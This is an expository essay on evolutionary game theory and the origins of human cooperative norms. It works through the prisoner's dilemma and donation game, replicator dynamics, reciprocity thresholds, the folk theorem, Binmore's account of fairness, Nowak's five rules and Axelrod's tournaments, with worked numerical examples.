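# Evolutionary game theory and the origins of human norms in repeated interaction

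## What is the puzzle of cooperation, and how is it studied?

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how behaviours spread or die out in a population when the success of each depends on what everybody else is doing. The biologists William Hamilton, George Price and John Maynard Smith founded it in the 1960s and 1970s to explain animal behaviour. Economists, political scientists and philosophers later used it to ask why people keep promises, return favours and punish cheats, even when they would gain by cheating. Some explain these norms as stable outcomes of games that people play repeatedly, either with the same partners or in front of a community that watches and remembers what they do.

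Suppose Ann and Ben are neighbouring farmers. Rain is coming, Ann's hay lies cut in the field, and Ben could give up his afternoon to help her bring it in. The hay is worth much more to Ann than the afternoon is to Ben. Next month Ben may need help with his roof, but Ann might not come, and he has no contract or other way to make her. If he considered only this afternoon, he would stay at home. Yet farmers in this position often do help, and their neighbours would criticise one who never did.

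### The prisoner's dilemma and the donation game

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each person's outcome depends on other people's choices as well as their own. A player's payoff is the number that represents their outcome, and their strategy is the rule they use to choose. The game that best fits Ben's afternoon is the prisoner's dilemma, which dates from about 1950. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, whose 1984 book *The Evolution of Cooperation* did much to make it famous, introduced it with the example of trade barriers. Each country is better off keeping its own barriers whatever the other does, so both keep them, and both end up worse off than if they had opened their markets together.

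Axelrod's payoffs have become standard. Each player cooperates or defects without knowing what the other will do, and the table gives the points for the player who chooses the row.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 (reward) | 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| Defect | 5 (temptation) | 1 (punishment) |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 instead of 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 instead of 0. Defecting is better either way, so two players who both see this get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The exact numbers matter less than their order. Taylor and Nowak (2007), in *Transforming the Dilemma*, call any game a prisoner's dilemma if temptation (5 here) is greater than reward (3), reward is greater than punishment (1), and punishment is greater than the sucker's payoff (0). They use "cooperation"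 only for the cooperative move in such a game, which is narrower than the everyday sense of working together.

A simpler version, the donation game, has just two quantities. A player may pay a cost *c* to give the other a larger benefit *b*. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the payoffs are these:

| | Other player helps | Other player does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Help | 2 | −1 |
| Do not help | 3 | 0 |

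The payoffs are in the same order as before, so this too is a prisoner's dilemma. It is simpler because refusing to help saves exactly 1 point whatever the other player does, whereas with Axelrod's payoffs defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. The constant saving makes the donation game easy to calculate with, but also less general. Taylor and Nowak show that the full prisoner's dilemma allows some outcomes that the two-number version rules out, such as a lasting mixture of cooperators and defectors under certain conditions.

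In a single round of either game, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Both players would be better off if they helped each other, but mutual help is not an equilibrium because each could then gain a point by withholding help.

### Why defectors take over

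Evolutionary models drop the assumption, made so far, that the two people involved can work out their own interests. Instead, each member of a large population has a strategy, members meet at random, and strategies that earn more than average become more common. *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics* (Taylor and Jonker, 1978) gave the equations for this process, now called replicator dynamics.

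Hauert (2013), in *Mathematical Models of Cooperation*, analyzes the game with costs and benefits. Let *x* be the share of cooperators. A defector meets a cooperator with probability *x* and so earns *xb* on average, where *b* is the benefit of receiving help. A cooperator has the same chance of receiving help but always bears the cost *c* of giving it, so it earns *xb* − *c*. The population average is *x*(*b* − *c*). Cooperators therefore earn *c*(1 − *x*) less than the average, and multiplying this shortfall by their share gives the rate at which that share changes, −*cx*(1 − *x*). The rate is negative in every mixed population, so cooperators decline until none are left.

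Taylor and Jonker also give a version that moves in steps, one generation at a time, and it is easier to follow with numbers:

new share = old share × (1 + own payoff) ÷ (1 + average payoff)

Suppose that half the population helps, with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1. A helper receives 3 half the time, which comes to 1.5 on average, and pays 1 every time, which leaves 0.5. A defector receives the same 1.5 and pays nothing. The population average is 1. The new share of helpers is 0.5 × 1.5 ÷ 2, or 37.5%. Repeating the calculation gives the following:

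| Step | Share of cooperators | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 37.5% | 0.13 | 1.13 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 24.1% | −0.28 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 11.8% | −0.65 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 3.4% | −0.90 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.3% | −0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Cooperation would still collapse, but more slowly, if everyone also had a fixed income of 9 points from other sources. The first step would then take cooperators only from 50% to 47.7%. Cooperation also collapses when nearly everyone cooperates at the start. With 99% cooperators and without the added income, the defectors' share grows by about a third at each step while they are rare, and they form the majority after fifteen steps.

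The last column shows the puzzle. At every step, the strategy with the higher payoff spreads, yet the population's average payoff falls. Selection on individual payoffs leads from a population of only cooperators, who would earn 2 points each, to one of only defectors, who earn nothing.

Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, any small group that switches to another strategy earns less than those who stay. In a population with 99% defectors and 1% cooperators, the defectors earn 0.03 each and the cooperators lose 0.97 each, so the cooperators die out and defection is evolutionarily stable. Unconditional cooperation is not, because a few defectors in a population of cooperators earn more than the cooperators do.

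Evolutionary stability and Nash equilibrium are closely related. Taylor and Nowak point out that a strategy which is strictly the best reply to itself is always evolutionarily stable. But evolutionary stability only guarantees resistance to small invasions of a very large population, by the alternatives the modeller has included. Taylor and Jonker found that with three strategies, a population may spiral back to a mixture that does not meet the definition of evolutionary stability. If generations are discrete, the population may also overshoot a mixture that does meet it.

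### Which assumptions produce the result

Whether cooperation collapses depends on who meets whom. Skyrms, in *Evolution, Norms, and the Social Contract*, considers the case where cooperators meet only other cooperators. They would earn 2 points each, defectors would earn nothing, and cooperation would spread. Cooperation can also spread when sorting is imperfect. If every player has a fraction *r* of their meetings with their own type and the rest with players drawn at random, cooperators earn more than defectors whenever 3*r* > 1, that is, when more than a third of meetings are sorted by type.

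Skyrms argues that all the proposed solutions to the prisoner's dilemma work by making cooperators more likely than chance to receive cooperation. This happens when relatives live together. It also happens when partners meet repeatedly and stop helping those who did not help them, because defectors then soon face defection.

The prisoner's dilemma may also be the wrong game for many real cases. Hauert lists musk oxen forming a defensive ring against wolves, meerkats standing guard and fish inspecting a predator, and says no one has settled whether any of these animals really face a prisoner's dilemma. His alternative is the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck on either side of a drift and both get home if either of them shovels. If the other driver shovels, it is best to stay in the car, but if he does not, it is better to do all the work than to stay stuck. With a benefit of 3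 for getting home and a total cost of 1 for the digging, which the drivers split if both dig, the replicator equation settles at 80% shovellers. The conflict of interest is far milder than in the prisoner's dilemma, but it remains, because everyone earns 2.4 in that mixture and would earn 2.5 if all of them dug.

Skyrms finds it "remarkably pessimistic" to take the prisoner's dilemma as the model for a whole society. He borrows one alternative from the philosopher David Hume, who described two men rowing a boat without having promised each other anything. Both do well if both row, but if only one rows, the boat goes in circles and he would have done better to rest. This is a stag hunt, a game in which rowing together and not rowing at all are both equilibria, and the difficulty is getting from the worse one to the better. In Skyrms's example, a person who joins in gets 4 if the other person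 joins and nothing if he does not, while a person who stays out gets 3 regardless. A person therefore does better on average by joining only if more than three-quarters of the people he might meet will join as well.

Skyrms does not think that one of these games is the correct one, since a society has many kinds of dealings and each game captures some of them. That seems right, and it limits what results about the prisoner's dilemma can show about human norms. The prisoner's dilemma is the hard case because its players face a temptation to defect that the rowers do not. If a mechanism can sustain cooperation despite that temptation, it does not follow that every human norm had to overcome one.

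### What counts as a norm

Ben helps Ann because he expects her help with the roof, but this is not yet a norm. Axelrod proposed a behavioural definition in 1986, in the work that introduced his "norms game", a simulation of punishment. On his definition, a norm exists in a social setting to the extent that people usually act in a certain way and are often punished when seen acting differently. A norm is therefore a matter of degree. It can be strong in one village and weak in the next, and it can grow or fade. Skyrms similarly defines norms as conventions backed by sanctions, whether a court judgment or merely the neighbours' disapproval.

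A rival account defines norms in terms of what people believe. *Mathematical frameworks for the analysis of norms* (Sontuoso, 2024) reports that researchers commonly follow the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who defines a social norm as a regularity that people prefer to follow provided that they expect others in the group to follow it and believe that others think it ought to be followed. If the farmers help each other only because a landlord fines those who refuse, and everyone privately thinks the rule absurd and knows that the others do too, their behavior meets Axelrod's definition but not Bicchieri's.

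Axelrod's definition of a norm is useful for modelling because an outsider can apply it by watching behaviour, without knowing what anyone is thinking. It is harder to apply when a norm works so well that nobody breaks it, because there is then no punishment to observe.

### Three things that "evolution" can mean

Taylor and Jonker noticed from the start that their equations fit more than one process. Individuals may have offspring who behave as they do, with the successful having more offspring, or individuals may switch to whatever behavior is doing well. They can switch by copying other people or by learning from their own experience, so there are three processes to distinguish.

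Under genetic selection, a person's payoff is the number of their children who survive. If a tendency to help neighbours with their hay is partly heritable, and helpers raise fewer children than shirkers, the tendency becomes rarer over many generations.

Strategies spread faster by copying than by genetic inheritance. Farmers notice that the man who never helps anyone has the best-kept farm, and some of them begin to do as he does. The payoff here is any kind of success that people can see and want for themselves. Hauert describes a simple rule in which a person compares his payoff with that of a randomly chosen neighbour and, if the neighbour is doing better, switches to the neighbour's strategy with a probability that grows with the gap. As the population and the neighbourhoods get larger, the results of this rule approach those of the replicator equation, so the same equation can describe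 changes in both genes and customs.

In individual learning, people change their behavior in response to rewards they have experienced themselves, without needing anyone to copy. For example, Ben stays at home one afternoon, finds that nothing bad happens, and stays at home again. This process can finish within a single season.

The three can favor different behavior. A custom of marrying late could spread because people copy those who grew rich by it, even if those who follow it have fewer children. A claim that a norm "evolved" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what people passed on and what counted as success. Most of the work on human norms concerns copying and learning. Skyrms includes cultural evolution in what he means by "evolution", and adds that a range of processes may then be relevant, involving people who reason well or badly to different degrees.

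### What a model of this kind can show

A model can show that something is possible. If a population of selfish individuals comes to help one another and keeps doing so under stated payoffs and a stated rule for copying, the result refutes the view, held by many people, that such helping requires exceptionally unselfish people or a government. A modeller can also find out which conditions matter by changing them one at a time.

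Mathematics cannot settle whether a particular norm arose in this way, because that is a historical question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* entry, a norm's useful function is usually not the reason it appeared. For example, farmers may have begun to help each other because a priest told them to, and continued because they benefited. A model of stability would then correctly explain why the custom lasted, but not how it began.

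The models also often allow too many outcomes. Skyrms expects several possible equilibria, with accidents of history deciding which one a society reaches. In one model that Sontuoso reviews, this depends on the kind of norm. When people choose between separate options, as with a dress code, their wish to be like their neighbours can sustain different local customs indefinitely. When the choice is one of degree, as with tipping, people converge on one level wherever they began. Sontuoso warns that in some models small changes to the parameters produce such different outcomes that the predictions are close to unfalsifiable. If a model could explain the opposite custom just as easily, there is little reason to believe its explanation of the existing one.

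A norm can be stable without being good. Gintis (2001), in *The Puzzle of Prosociality*, shows that norms can persist in a stable equilibrium even when they lower the payoffs of individuals and of the group as a whole. A duty to avenge every insult, for example, might last as long as a duty to return favours. Skyrms says that an evolutionary theory of the social contract does not establish what we ought to do or agree to. He adds that the traditional theories do not either, whatever their proponents claim.

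## When does repeated meeting make cooperation pay?

If Ben and Ann will farm side by side for years and he refuses to help with her hay, he may lose her help many times over. Whether that loss outweighs the afternoon he saves depends on how likely they are to meet again. In the donation game, the condition for the loss to be greater is a single inequality.

### The threshold for reciprocity

Let *w* be the continuation probability, the chance that the same two players meet again after each round. A second round occurs with probability *w*, a third with probability *w*², and so on. The expected number of rounds is therefore 1 + *w* + *w*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *w*). At *w* = 0.9, two players can expect ten rounds.

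Suppose both are reciprocators, who help in the first round and go on helping as long as the other does. Each earns *b* − *c* per round, or (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) in all. A defector who meets a reciprocator takes *b* once and gets nothing afterwards, because the reciprocator stops helping. In a population of reciprocators, a rare defector therefore does worse than everyone else if

(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*

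Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* gives *b* − *c* > *b* − *wb*, and hence *w* > *c*/*b*. The chance of another round must exceed the ratio of cost to benefit. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1 the threshold is 1/3:

| Chance of another round | Expected rounds | Reciprocator with a reciprocator | Defector with a reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
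| 0.9 | 10 | 20 | 3 |

This is a condition for reciprocity to last once it is common, but it does not explain how reciprocity starts. A lone reciprocator among defectors loses *c* in the first round and gets nothing back. Reciprocators earn more than defectors only if their share of the population exceeds *c*(1 − *w*)/(*w*(*b* − *c*)). With the same *b* and *c*, this share is half the population at *w* = 0.5, about 6% at *w* = 0.9, and nearly the whole population when *w* is just above the threshold of 1/3.

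The derivation also gives future benefits the same weight as present ones, which Nowak and Sigmund (2007), in *How Populations Cohere*, think is unlikely in real evolution. They therefore include a discount in *w*, which makes cooperation harder to sustain. If Ben and Ann have a 40% chance of meeting again, but Ben values future help at only 80% of present help, the effective *w* is 0.32, and he does better to stay at home.

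Cooperation requires a longer future under Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. His condition concerns tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Two such players earn 3/(1 − *w*) each. Someone who always defects against tit-for-tat earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is no better than cooperating if *w* is at least 1/2. But a player can also alternate between defecting and cooperating. He earns 5, then 0 when tit-for-tat copies his defection, then 5 again, for a total of 5/(1 − *w*²).

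| Chance of another round | Cooperate with tit-for-tat | Always defect | Defect every other round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 0.8 | 15.0 | 9.0 | 13.9 |

At *w* = 0.6, the permanent defector already does worse than the cooperators, but the alternator still does better. Alternating stops doing better than cooperating only when *w* reaches 2/3, so Axelrod's condition requires a *w* of at least 2/3, or an average of at least three rounds. In the donation game, both ways of cheating have the same threshold, *c*/*b*.

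Harsher punishment also removes the benefit of alternating between defection and cooperation. Nowak and Sigmund's calculation uses "grim", a strategy that never cooperates again after a single defection. With grim, a 1/2 chance of another round is enough to sustain cooperation under Axelrod's payoffs. Permanent punishment works with a shorter expected future than one round of punishment does, but it leaves the players no way to recover from a mistake.

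### When the players know the end

Suppose Ann will emigrate after exactly ten more exchanges, and both farmers know it. Neither helps in the tenth, because no later exchange depends on it. Both can foresee this, so they know that refusing in the ninth won't change what happens in the tenth, and neither helps in the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to the eighth and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction, and it applies to a thousand rounds as well as to ten.

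If every exchange has the same chance of leading to another, Ben has no known last round to reason back from, and he always faces the same calculation as on the first day. Axelrod (2000) calls the influence of these later meetings "the shadow of the future" and argues that it can support cooperation even among egoists.

Skyrms (2022) points out in *The Social Contract, the Game of Life* that the number of rounds must have no upper limit, so uncertainty about the end date is not enough. If Ann might leave at any time but will certainly be gone within forty years, cooperation can unravel backwards from the fortieth year. Since people die, this looks like a serious objection to the whole approach.

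People do not seem to behave as backward induction requires. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the RAND Corporation, had two people play a version of the prisoner's dilemma one hundred times. Both players cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in 14. Flood concluded that Nash equilibrium was a poor guide to behaviour. John Nash replied that the hundred rounds were one long game, in which a strategy includes reactions to what the other player has done. He wrote that cooperating until the other player defects, and always defecting after that, was "very nearly" an equilibrium of that game, and would be a true one if the stopping point were indeterminate. He also doubted that anyone could reason through a hundred steps of backward induction.

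Nash's "very nearly" has an exact meaning. In a hundred rounds of the donation game with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, two players who follow this strategy earn 200 points each. A player who defects only in the last round earns 201, a gain of a hundredth of a point per round. Anyone content to come that close to the best possible result has no reason to change strategy.

Limited reasoning can have the same effect. Skyrms describes a result by Abraham Neyman about games between simple machines. A machine needs almost no memory to play tit-for-tat, but it must count the rounds to play tit-for-tat until the last round and then defect, and a small machine cannot count that high if the game is long enough. Players who think afresh at every stage may still cooperate early and defect as the end approaches.

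Cooperation can also survive when players know which round is last, if they are unsure about each other. Suppose two rounds are left and Ann thinks Ben has probability *p* of being someone who always returns help. Helping him now lowers her payoff by 1 and, with probability *p*, raises it by 3 in the last round, so she gains on average by helping if *p* is greater than 1/3. In longer games a much smaller chance can be enough, because even a selfish Ben gains by acting like someone who always returns help until near the end.

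Of these fixes, the one based on doubt about the other player's motives seems closest to ordinary life, since neighbours rarely know these for certain. Under all of them, though, we should expect some cheating towards the end.

### The folk theorem

So far Ann and Ben have either helped each other every time or not at all. The threat of losing future help can support many other arrangements, and the folk theorem describes their range. It is called a folk theorem because game theorists knew the result for some time before anyone wrote it out.

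Fudenberg and Maskin proved a strong version of the folk theorem in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (1986). If the players are patient enough, an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game can yield any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce, provided that each player gets more than the others could hold him down to. The equilibrium is also "perfect", meaning that the players would find it in their interest to carry out their threats. With three or more players, the proof needs a further condition that makes it possible to single out one offender for punishment. Fudenberg and Maskin also showed that long but finite games come close to the same range of outcomes if the players have slight doubts about each other's payoffs.

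In the donation game, a player can guarantee himself at least 0 by never helping, and the other player can hold him to 0 by never helping either. Any feasible arrangement that gives both players more than 0 on average can therefore be sustained as an equilibrium if they are patient enough. It is also an equilibrium for neither player to help, however patient they are.

| Arrangement | Ann's average per round | Ben's average per round |
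|---|---|---|
| Both help every time | 2 | 2 |
| Both help every second time | 1 | 1 |
| Ann helps every time, Ben every second time | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Neither ever helps | 0 | 0 |

The lopsided arrangement can last even though Ben gets five times as much as Ann. Suppose *w* is 0.9 and each of them will stop helping for good if the other breaks the pattern. Ann is most tempted to break it in a round when it is Ben's turn to help. If she takes his help and gives none, she earns 3 points in that round and nothing afterwards. If she helps as usual, she can expect about 5.8 points from that round onwards, so she does better to keep to the arrangement.

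The theorem can apply to real neighbours even though they do not play the same game every time. Skyrms notes that James Friedman's earlier version, from 1971, allows the game to change from round to round, so neighbours could help each other with hay one month and a roof the next. What players can observe matters more. The basic versions require every player to observe every move, while later versions allow a noisy public signal instead, with restrictions on the noise.

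Gintis makes a different objection in *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice* (2006). He argues that with several players, the equilibria in the folk theorem lack dynamic stability. Even if no single player would gain by changing strategy, a population may not reach the equilibrium through copying and learning, or return to it after a disturbance. This is a serious gap for an evolutionary account of norms, which must explain how a population reaches an equilibrium as well as why it stays there.

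Even without that gap, the theorem predicts very little because it permits so many outcomes. It is consistent with a village where everyone helps, one where no one does, and one where Ann's family serves Ben's for a century. It does rule out arrangements that leave someone worse off than he would be on his own, and the calculation of *w* rules out cooperation where people seldom meet again. Something else has to explain which of the remaining arrangements a society has.

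### Norms as a way of choosing an equilibrium

The British economist Ken Binmore (2006) proposes that fairness norms evolved as a way to select one of the infinitely many efficient equilibria in the repeated game that our prehuman ancestors played. An equilibrium is efficient if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. A rule of the road works similarly. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both safe if everyone does the same, and the rule determines which side everyone uses.

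In *The Origins of Fair Play*, Binmore (2007) considers small problems, such as whose turn it is to wash the dishes and who goes first through a door. People solve these problems so easily that they do not notice them. He thinks scholars wasted effort on the one-shot prisoner's dilemma because it lacks the conditions that make cooperation rational.

Binmore borrows his account of how the device works from the philosopher John Rawls. In Rawls's "original position", people choose the terms of their society without knowing who in it they will be. Binmore believes that people solve everyday problems as if they had bargained in this way, although they have no time to do so and are not aware of it. Ślepowroński, in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy*, illustrates the choice with a game of Binmore's in which Adam and Eve must meet in one of ten places. If they fail to meet, Adam gets 4 and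 Eve gets 2. Three of the places stand out:

| Place | Adam's payoff | Eve's payoff | Adam's gain from meeting | Eve's gain from meeting | Why choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 28 | 26 | 24 | 24 | Equal gains |
| 7 | 34 | 22 | 30 | 20 | Largest product of gains, the result of hard bargaining between equals |
| 8 | 40 | 18 | 36 | 16 | Largest total |

Adam and Eve can't use "fairness" to choose a place until they also have a rate of exchange between his points and hers, which Binmore calls a social index. If each of Eve's points counts double, the largest total moves from place 8 to place 3, where Adam gets 16 and Eve gets 34. Binmore thinks people with a common culture weigh each other's interests in much the same way because social evolution has shaped the weights. He expects the method to be the same everywhere but the weights to differ between cultures.

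This is the weakest point in the explanation, because freely chosen weights allow almost any arrangement, just as the folk theorem did. Without an independent measure of the weights, saying that a society's norm selected an equilibrium comes close to restating that the society has the norm. The theory would gain real content if someone could, for example, infer a society's weights from how its members share meat and then correctly predict how they share water.

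Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, doubts that Binmore can explain why a sense of justice evolved. Binmore assumes that people care only about their own interests, so he must also suppose that hunter-gatherers watched each other closely enough to enforce cooperation. Seabright argues that intuitions about justice would then have brought no advantage. Binmore could answer that people who watch and punish each other can enforce a division of meat, but still need shared ideas of fairness to choose which division to enforce. This answer explains less well why people care about fairness when nobody is watching. Gintis explains that better, because he thinks that evolution gave human beings emotions that favour prosocial behaviour.

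Skyrms also treats the choice among equilibria as the main question, but he shows that the answer depends on why people cooperate. If they cooperate in a long but finite game because their reasoning is limited, Binmore's account still mostly holds. But if they cooperate because of what they believe about each other, selecting a norm means selecting beliefs, and Skyrms remarks that a social planner might in effect be choosing a propaganda campaign.

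A community may also coordinate by following precedent or a leader, and Ślepowroński criticises Binmore for not comparing fairness with other ways of coordinating. The general claim that people learn from norms which of many workable arrangements to expect from each other is convincing, and it explains why neighbouring societies can have different customs that both last. Game theory cannot supply the evidence needed for the narrower claim that evolution built one particular fairness procedure into everyone.

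### Nowak's five rules

Natural selection can favor helping in other circumstances besides repeated meeting. In 2006 the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak listed the rule *w* > *c*/*b* with four others, and he and Karl Sigmund discussed all five a year later. They call the rules "laws of nature", which is too strong, because each is a result about a particular model.

| Mechanism | Condition | Main assumptions | Main criticism |
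|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | *r* > *c*/*b*, where *r* is genetic relatedness | Helper and recipient are relatives | Biologists dispute whether this is one mechanism among several or a description of them all |
| Direct reciprocity | *w* > *c*/*b* | The same two players meet again, recognise each other and remember | Universal defection is stable too, and mistakes can set off retaliation |
| Indirect reciprocity | *q* > *c*/*b*, where *q* is the chance of knowing someone's reputation | Partners never meet twice, and donors act on the recipient's record | The simplest way of scoring reputations is not evolutionarily stable |
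| Networks | *b*/*c* > *k*, where *k* is the average number of neighbours | People deal only with a few neighbours and copy the successful ones; payoffs matter little to overall success | It fails for people with many contacts unless the benefit is very large |
| Group selection | *b*/*c* > 1 + *z* + *n*/*m*, for *m* groups of at most *n* members that each accept *z* migrants in their lifetime | Many large groups, which rarely split; payoffs matter little to overall success | Modest migration is enough to defeat it |

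With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the network rule requires an average of fewer than three neighbours, and most farmers deal with more people than that. Under the group rule, *b*/*c* must exceed 1 + 50/100 = 1.5 for a hundred groups of up to fifty people, so helping is favoured if nobody moves between groups. If each group takes in two migrants over its lifetime, the threshold rises to 3.5 and selection no longer favours helping. Group selection is therefore a doubtful basis for human norms wherever people regularly marry into other groups.

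Biologists have argued most over the kin rule, which William Hamilton published in 1964. Relatedness is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for cousins, so with the same *b* and *c*, selection favours helping a brother but not a cousin. Nowak and Sigmund think it is unclear exactly how kin selection relates to the network and group mechanisms. They cite work by Edward Wilson and Bert Hölldobler suggesting that much of the cooperation among social insects is due to group selection rather than kin selection.

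Other theorists read *r* more broadly, as the share of meetings in which individuals are matched by type, whatever the cause. On that reading, the other mechanisms are just further ways of matching individuals, and a list of five separate rules is misleading. The disagreement is partly about classification. Separating the mechanisms is still useful for human norms, because a village that wants more cooperation can influence how often people meet or what they know about each other, but not their ancestry.

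When the kin, network or group condition holds, selection in these models favours helpers even while they are rare. The two conditions for reciprocity guarantee only that helpers can persist once they are common. Nowak and Sigmund note that every strategy of direct reciprocity, from the most forgiving to the most severe, needs *w* > *c*/*b*, but these strategies fare very differently once players make mistakes.

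## Which strategies do well in repeated play?

When *w* is greater than *c*/*b*, Ben can gain from a long exchange of favours with Ann. He still has to decide what to do if she doesn't turn up one day, and how soon to trust her again. In 1979 Axelrod looked for a good rule for such decisions by holding a competition between computer programs.

### Axelrod's two tournaments

Specialists from five disciplines sent in fourteen programs. Each program played every other one, a copy of itself, and a program called Random that cooperated half the time. The entrants knew that every match would last 200 moves, and each move earned a player 5, 3, 1 or 0 points. Two programs that always cooperated would earn 600 points each, and two that always defected would earn 200 each. The program with the highest average over its fifteen matches would win, even if some opponents had outscored it head to head.

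Tit-for-tat won the tournament that Axelrod reported in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), with an average of 504 points. It was the simplest entry, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto. The next seven places also went to programs that Axelrod called "nice", meaning that they do not defect first. The lowest of these eight averaged 472 points, and the best of the other entries averaged 401.

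The nice programs scored well because they earned about 600 points whenever they met each other. Their ranking among themselves depended mostly on their scores against two less friendly programs, which Axelrod called kingmakers. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the scores. Tit-for-tat earned 597 points against each kingmaker. James Friedman, whose early version of the folk theorem is discussed above, entered the unforgiving strategy grim, which earned 307 points against one kingmaker and 207 against the other. Grim outscored tit-for-tat against Random, 598 to 441, but not by enough to make up the difference.

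Axelrod circulated the results and held a second tournament, which he described in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). It drew 62 entries from six countries, mostly from computer hobbyists. Each move now had a 0.346% chance of being the last, so nobody could plan to defect at the end. In practice Axelrod drew five match lengths beforehand, averaging 151 moves, and used them for every pair. Rapoport resubmitted tit-for-tat, and it won again.

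Axelrod then calculated what would happen if successful entries multiplied. He already had every program's score against every other, so he could let each one's share of the population grow or shrink with its average score and repeat this for many generations. The lowest-ranked programs soon disappeared. A program by Paul Harrington, the only one in the top fifteen that would defect first, spread for a while and then declined because the programs it exploited were dying out. Tit-for-tat became the most common program and was still gaining after a thousand generations.

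Axelrod put tit-for-tat's success down to four traits. It is nice, which keeps it out of unnecessary quarrels, and retaliatory, so an opponent that defects soon loses by it. It is also forgiving, so a single defection does not ruin the rest of the match as it did for grim. Finally, it is clear, so an opponent can easily work out that cooperating is the best reply. In contrast, nobody has a reason to cooperate with Random, whose moves do not depend on what the other player did.

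### How a few reciprocators can get started

In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod also asked how a cooperative strategy could become established where most players do not cooperate. A lone reciprocator among defectors loses, but a small cluster of reciprocators can succeed if enough of their interactions are with each other.

Suppose *w* is 0.9 and everyone defects, so each player earns 1 point a round, or 10 points in an average match. Then a few tit-for-tat players arrive. A newcomer who meets a defector earns nothing in the first round and 1 point in each later round, for an average of 9. Two newcomers who meet average 30 points each. If a fraction *p* of a newcomer's matches are with other newcomers, the newcomer averages 30*p* + 9(1 − *p*) points a match. This is more than 10 when *p* is greater than 1/21, so newcomers do better than the defectors even if only one in twenty of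 their matches is with another newcomer.

The 6% in the previous section was a share of the whole population because everyone met at random. When reciprocators instead live near each other or seek each other out, a handful among millions can be enough.

Unlike tit-for-tat players, defectors do worse the more they cluster. In a population of tit-for-tat players, who earn 30 points per match with each other, a defector earns 14 points against a tit-for-tat player and only 10 against another defector. This asymmetry is probably the most useful result in Axelrod's theory for explaining how norms begin, since families and small settlements already provide the clusters.

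### How much depends on the tournament

Rapoport and colleagues argue that tit-for-tat won because of the way Axelrod organised the competition. They used the scores from the first tournament to recalculate the result as a two-stage contest. The fifteen programs played in three groups of five, and the group winners met in a final. Over all 756,756 ways of forming the groups, tit-for-tat won only 11% of the contests. A program by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi won 30%, and another by Stein and Rapoport won 25%. When the eight nice programs played only each other, tit-for-tat tied for last place.

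The two more successful programs seem to have gained their advantage over tit-for-tat in a match by knowing its length. Each earned 600 points against tit-for-tat and left it with 595, which is exactly what happens if a program cooperates for 198 moves and defects in the last two. Each earned 596 against the other, as they would if both did this. Axelrod removed knowledge of when the match would end in the second tournament, which seems to weaken this objection.

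Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by the number of opponents they outscored. Tit-for-tat came last, because it never defects more often than its opponent and so can never finish ahead. I find this a weaker criticism of the theory, since a strategy spreads in a large population by earning a lot, even if its partners earn slightly more. Their point about payoffs is harder to answer. They suspect that tit-for-tat would not win if a single betrayal lost a player 200 points and mutual cooperation earned only 1.

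The choice of opponents matters more than any of this. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original code of the entries and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. The results varied because some programs make random choices. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. Borufsen's program played much like tit-for-tat but had ways to end cycles of retaliation and checked every 25 moves whether its opponent was worth cooperating with. The program that originally finished second dropped to twelfth, possibly because its code contained an error that affected the 1980 result.

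Knight and colleagues then added newer strategies from a public library. With up to four newcomers, tit-for-tat still won between 61% and 85% of the tournaments. With all 209, programs that a computer had trained by trial and error took most of the top places, and the best original entry, Borufsen's, came sixteenth. The original entries were unusually favorable opponents for tit-for-tat. They cooperated in 75% of their moves, and many of their authors had read about the first tournament and designed programs to cooperate with strategies like its winner, so tit-for-tat's second victory does not independently confirm its first.

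A tournament in 2004 let people enter more than one program, which left it open to manipulation. Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, describe how a team from Southampton University entered 60 programs that recognised each other and worked together to raise the score of one member. Three of these programs took the top places, but any of them would have done much worse without the others.

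*Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) reports the broadest test so far, with about 45,600 tournaments of 3 to 195 randomly chosen strategies. Some matches had a fixed length and others a random one, and in half of the tournaments errors sometimes changed a player's move. No strategy did well in all of these conditions. The winners were usually nice when there were no errors, and they punished defection, as Axelrod had advised. But he had also advised players not to be envious or too clever, and many winners were both. They cooperated with strong opponents and exploited weak ones. Several of these winners had been trained against strategies from the same library as their tournament opponents, an advantage they might not have elsewhere.

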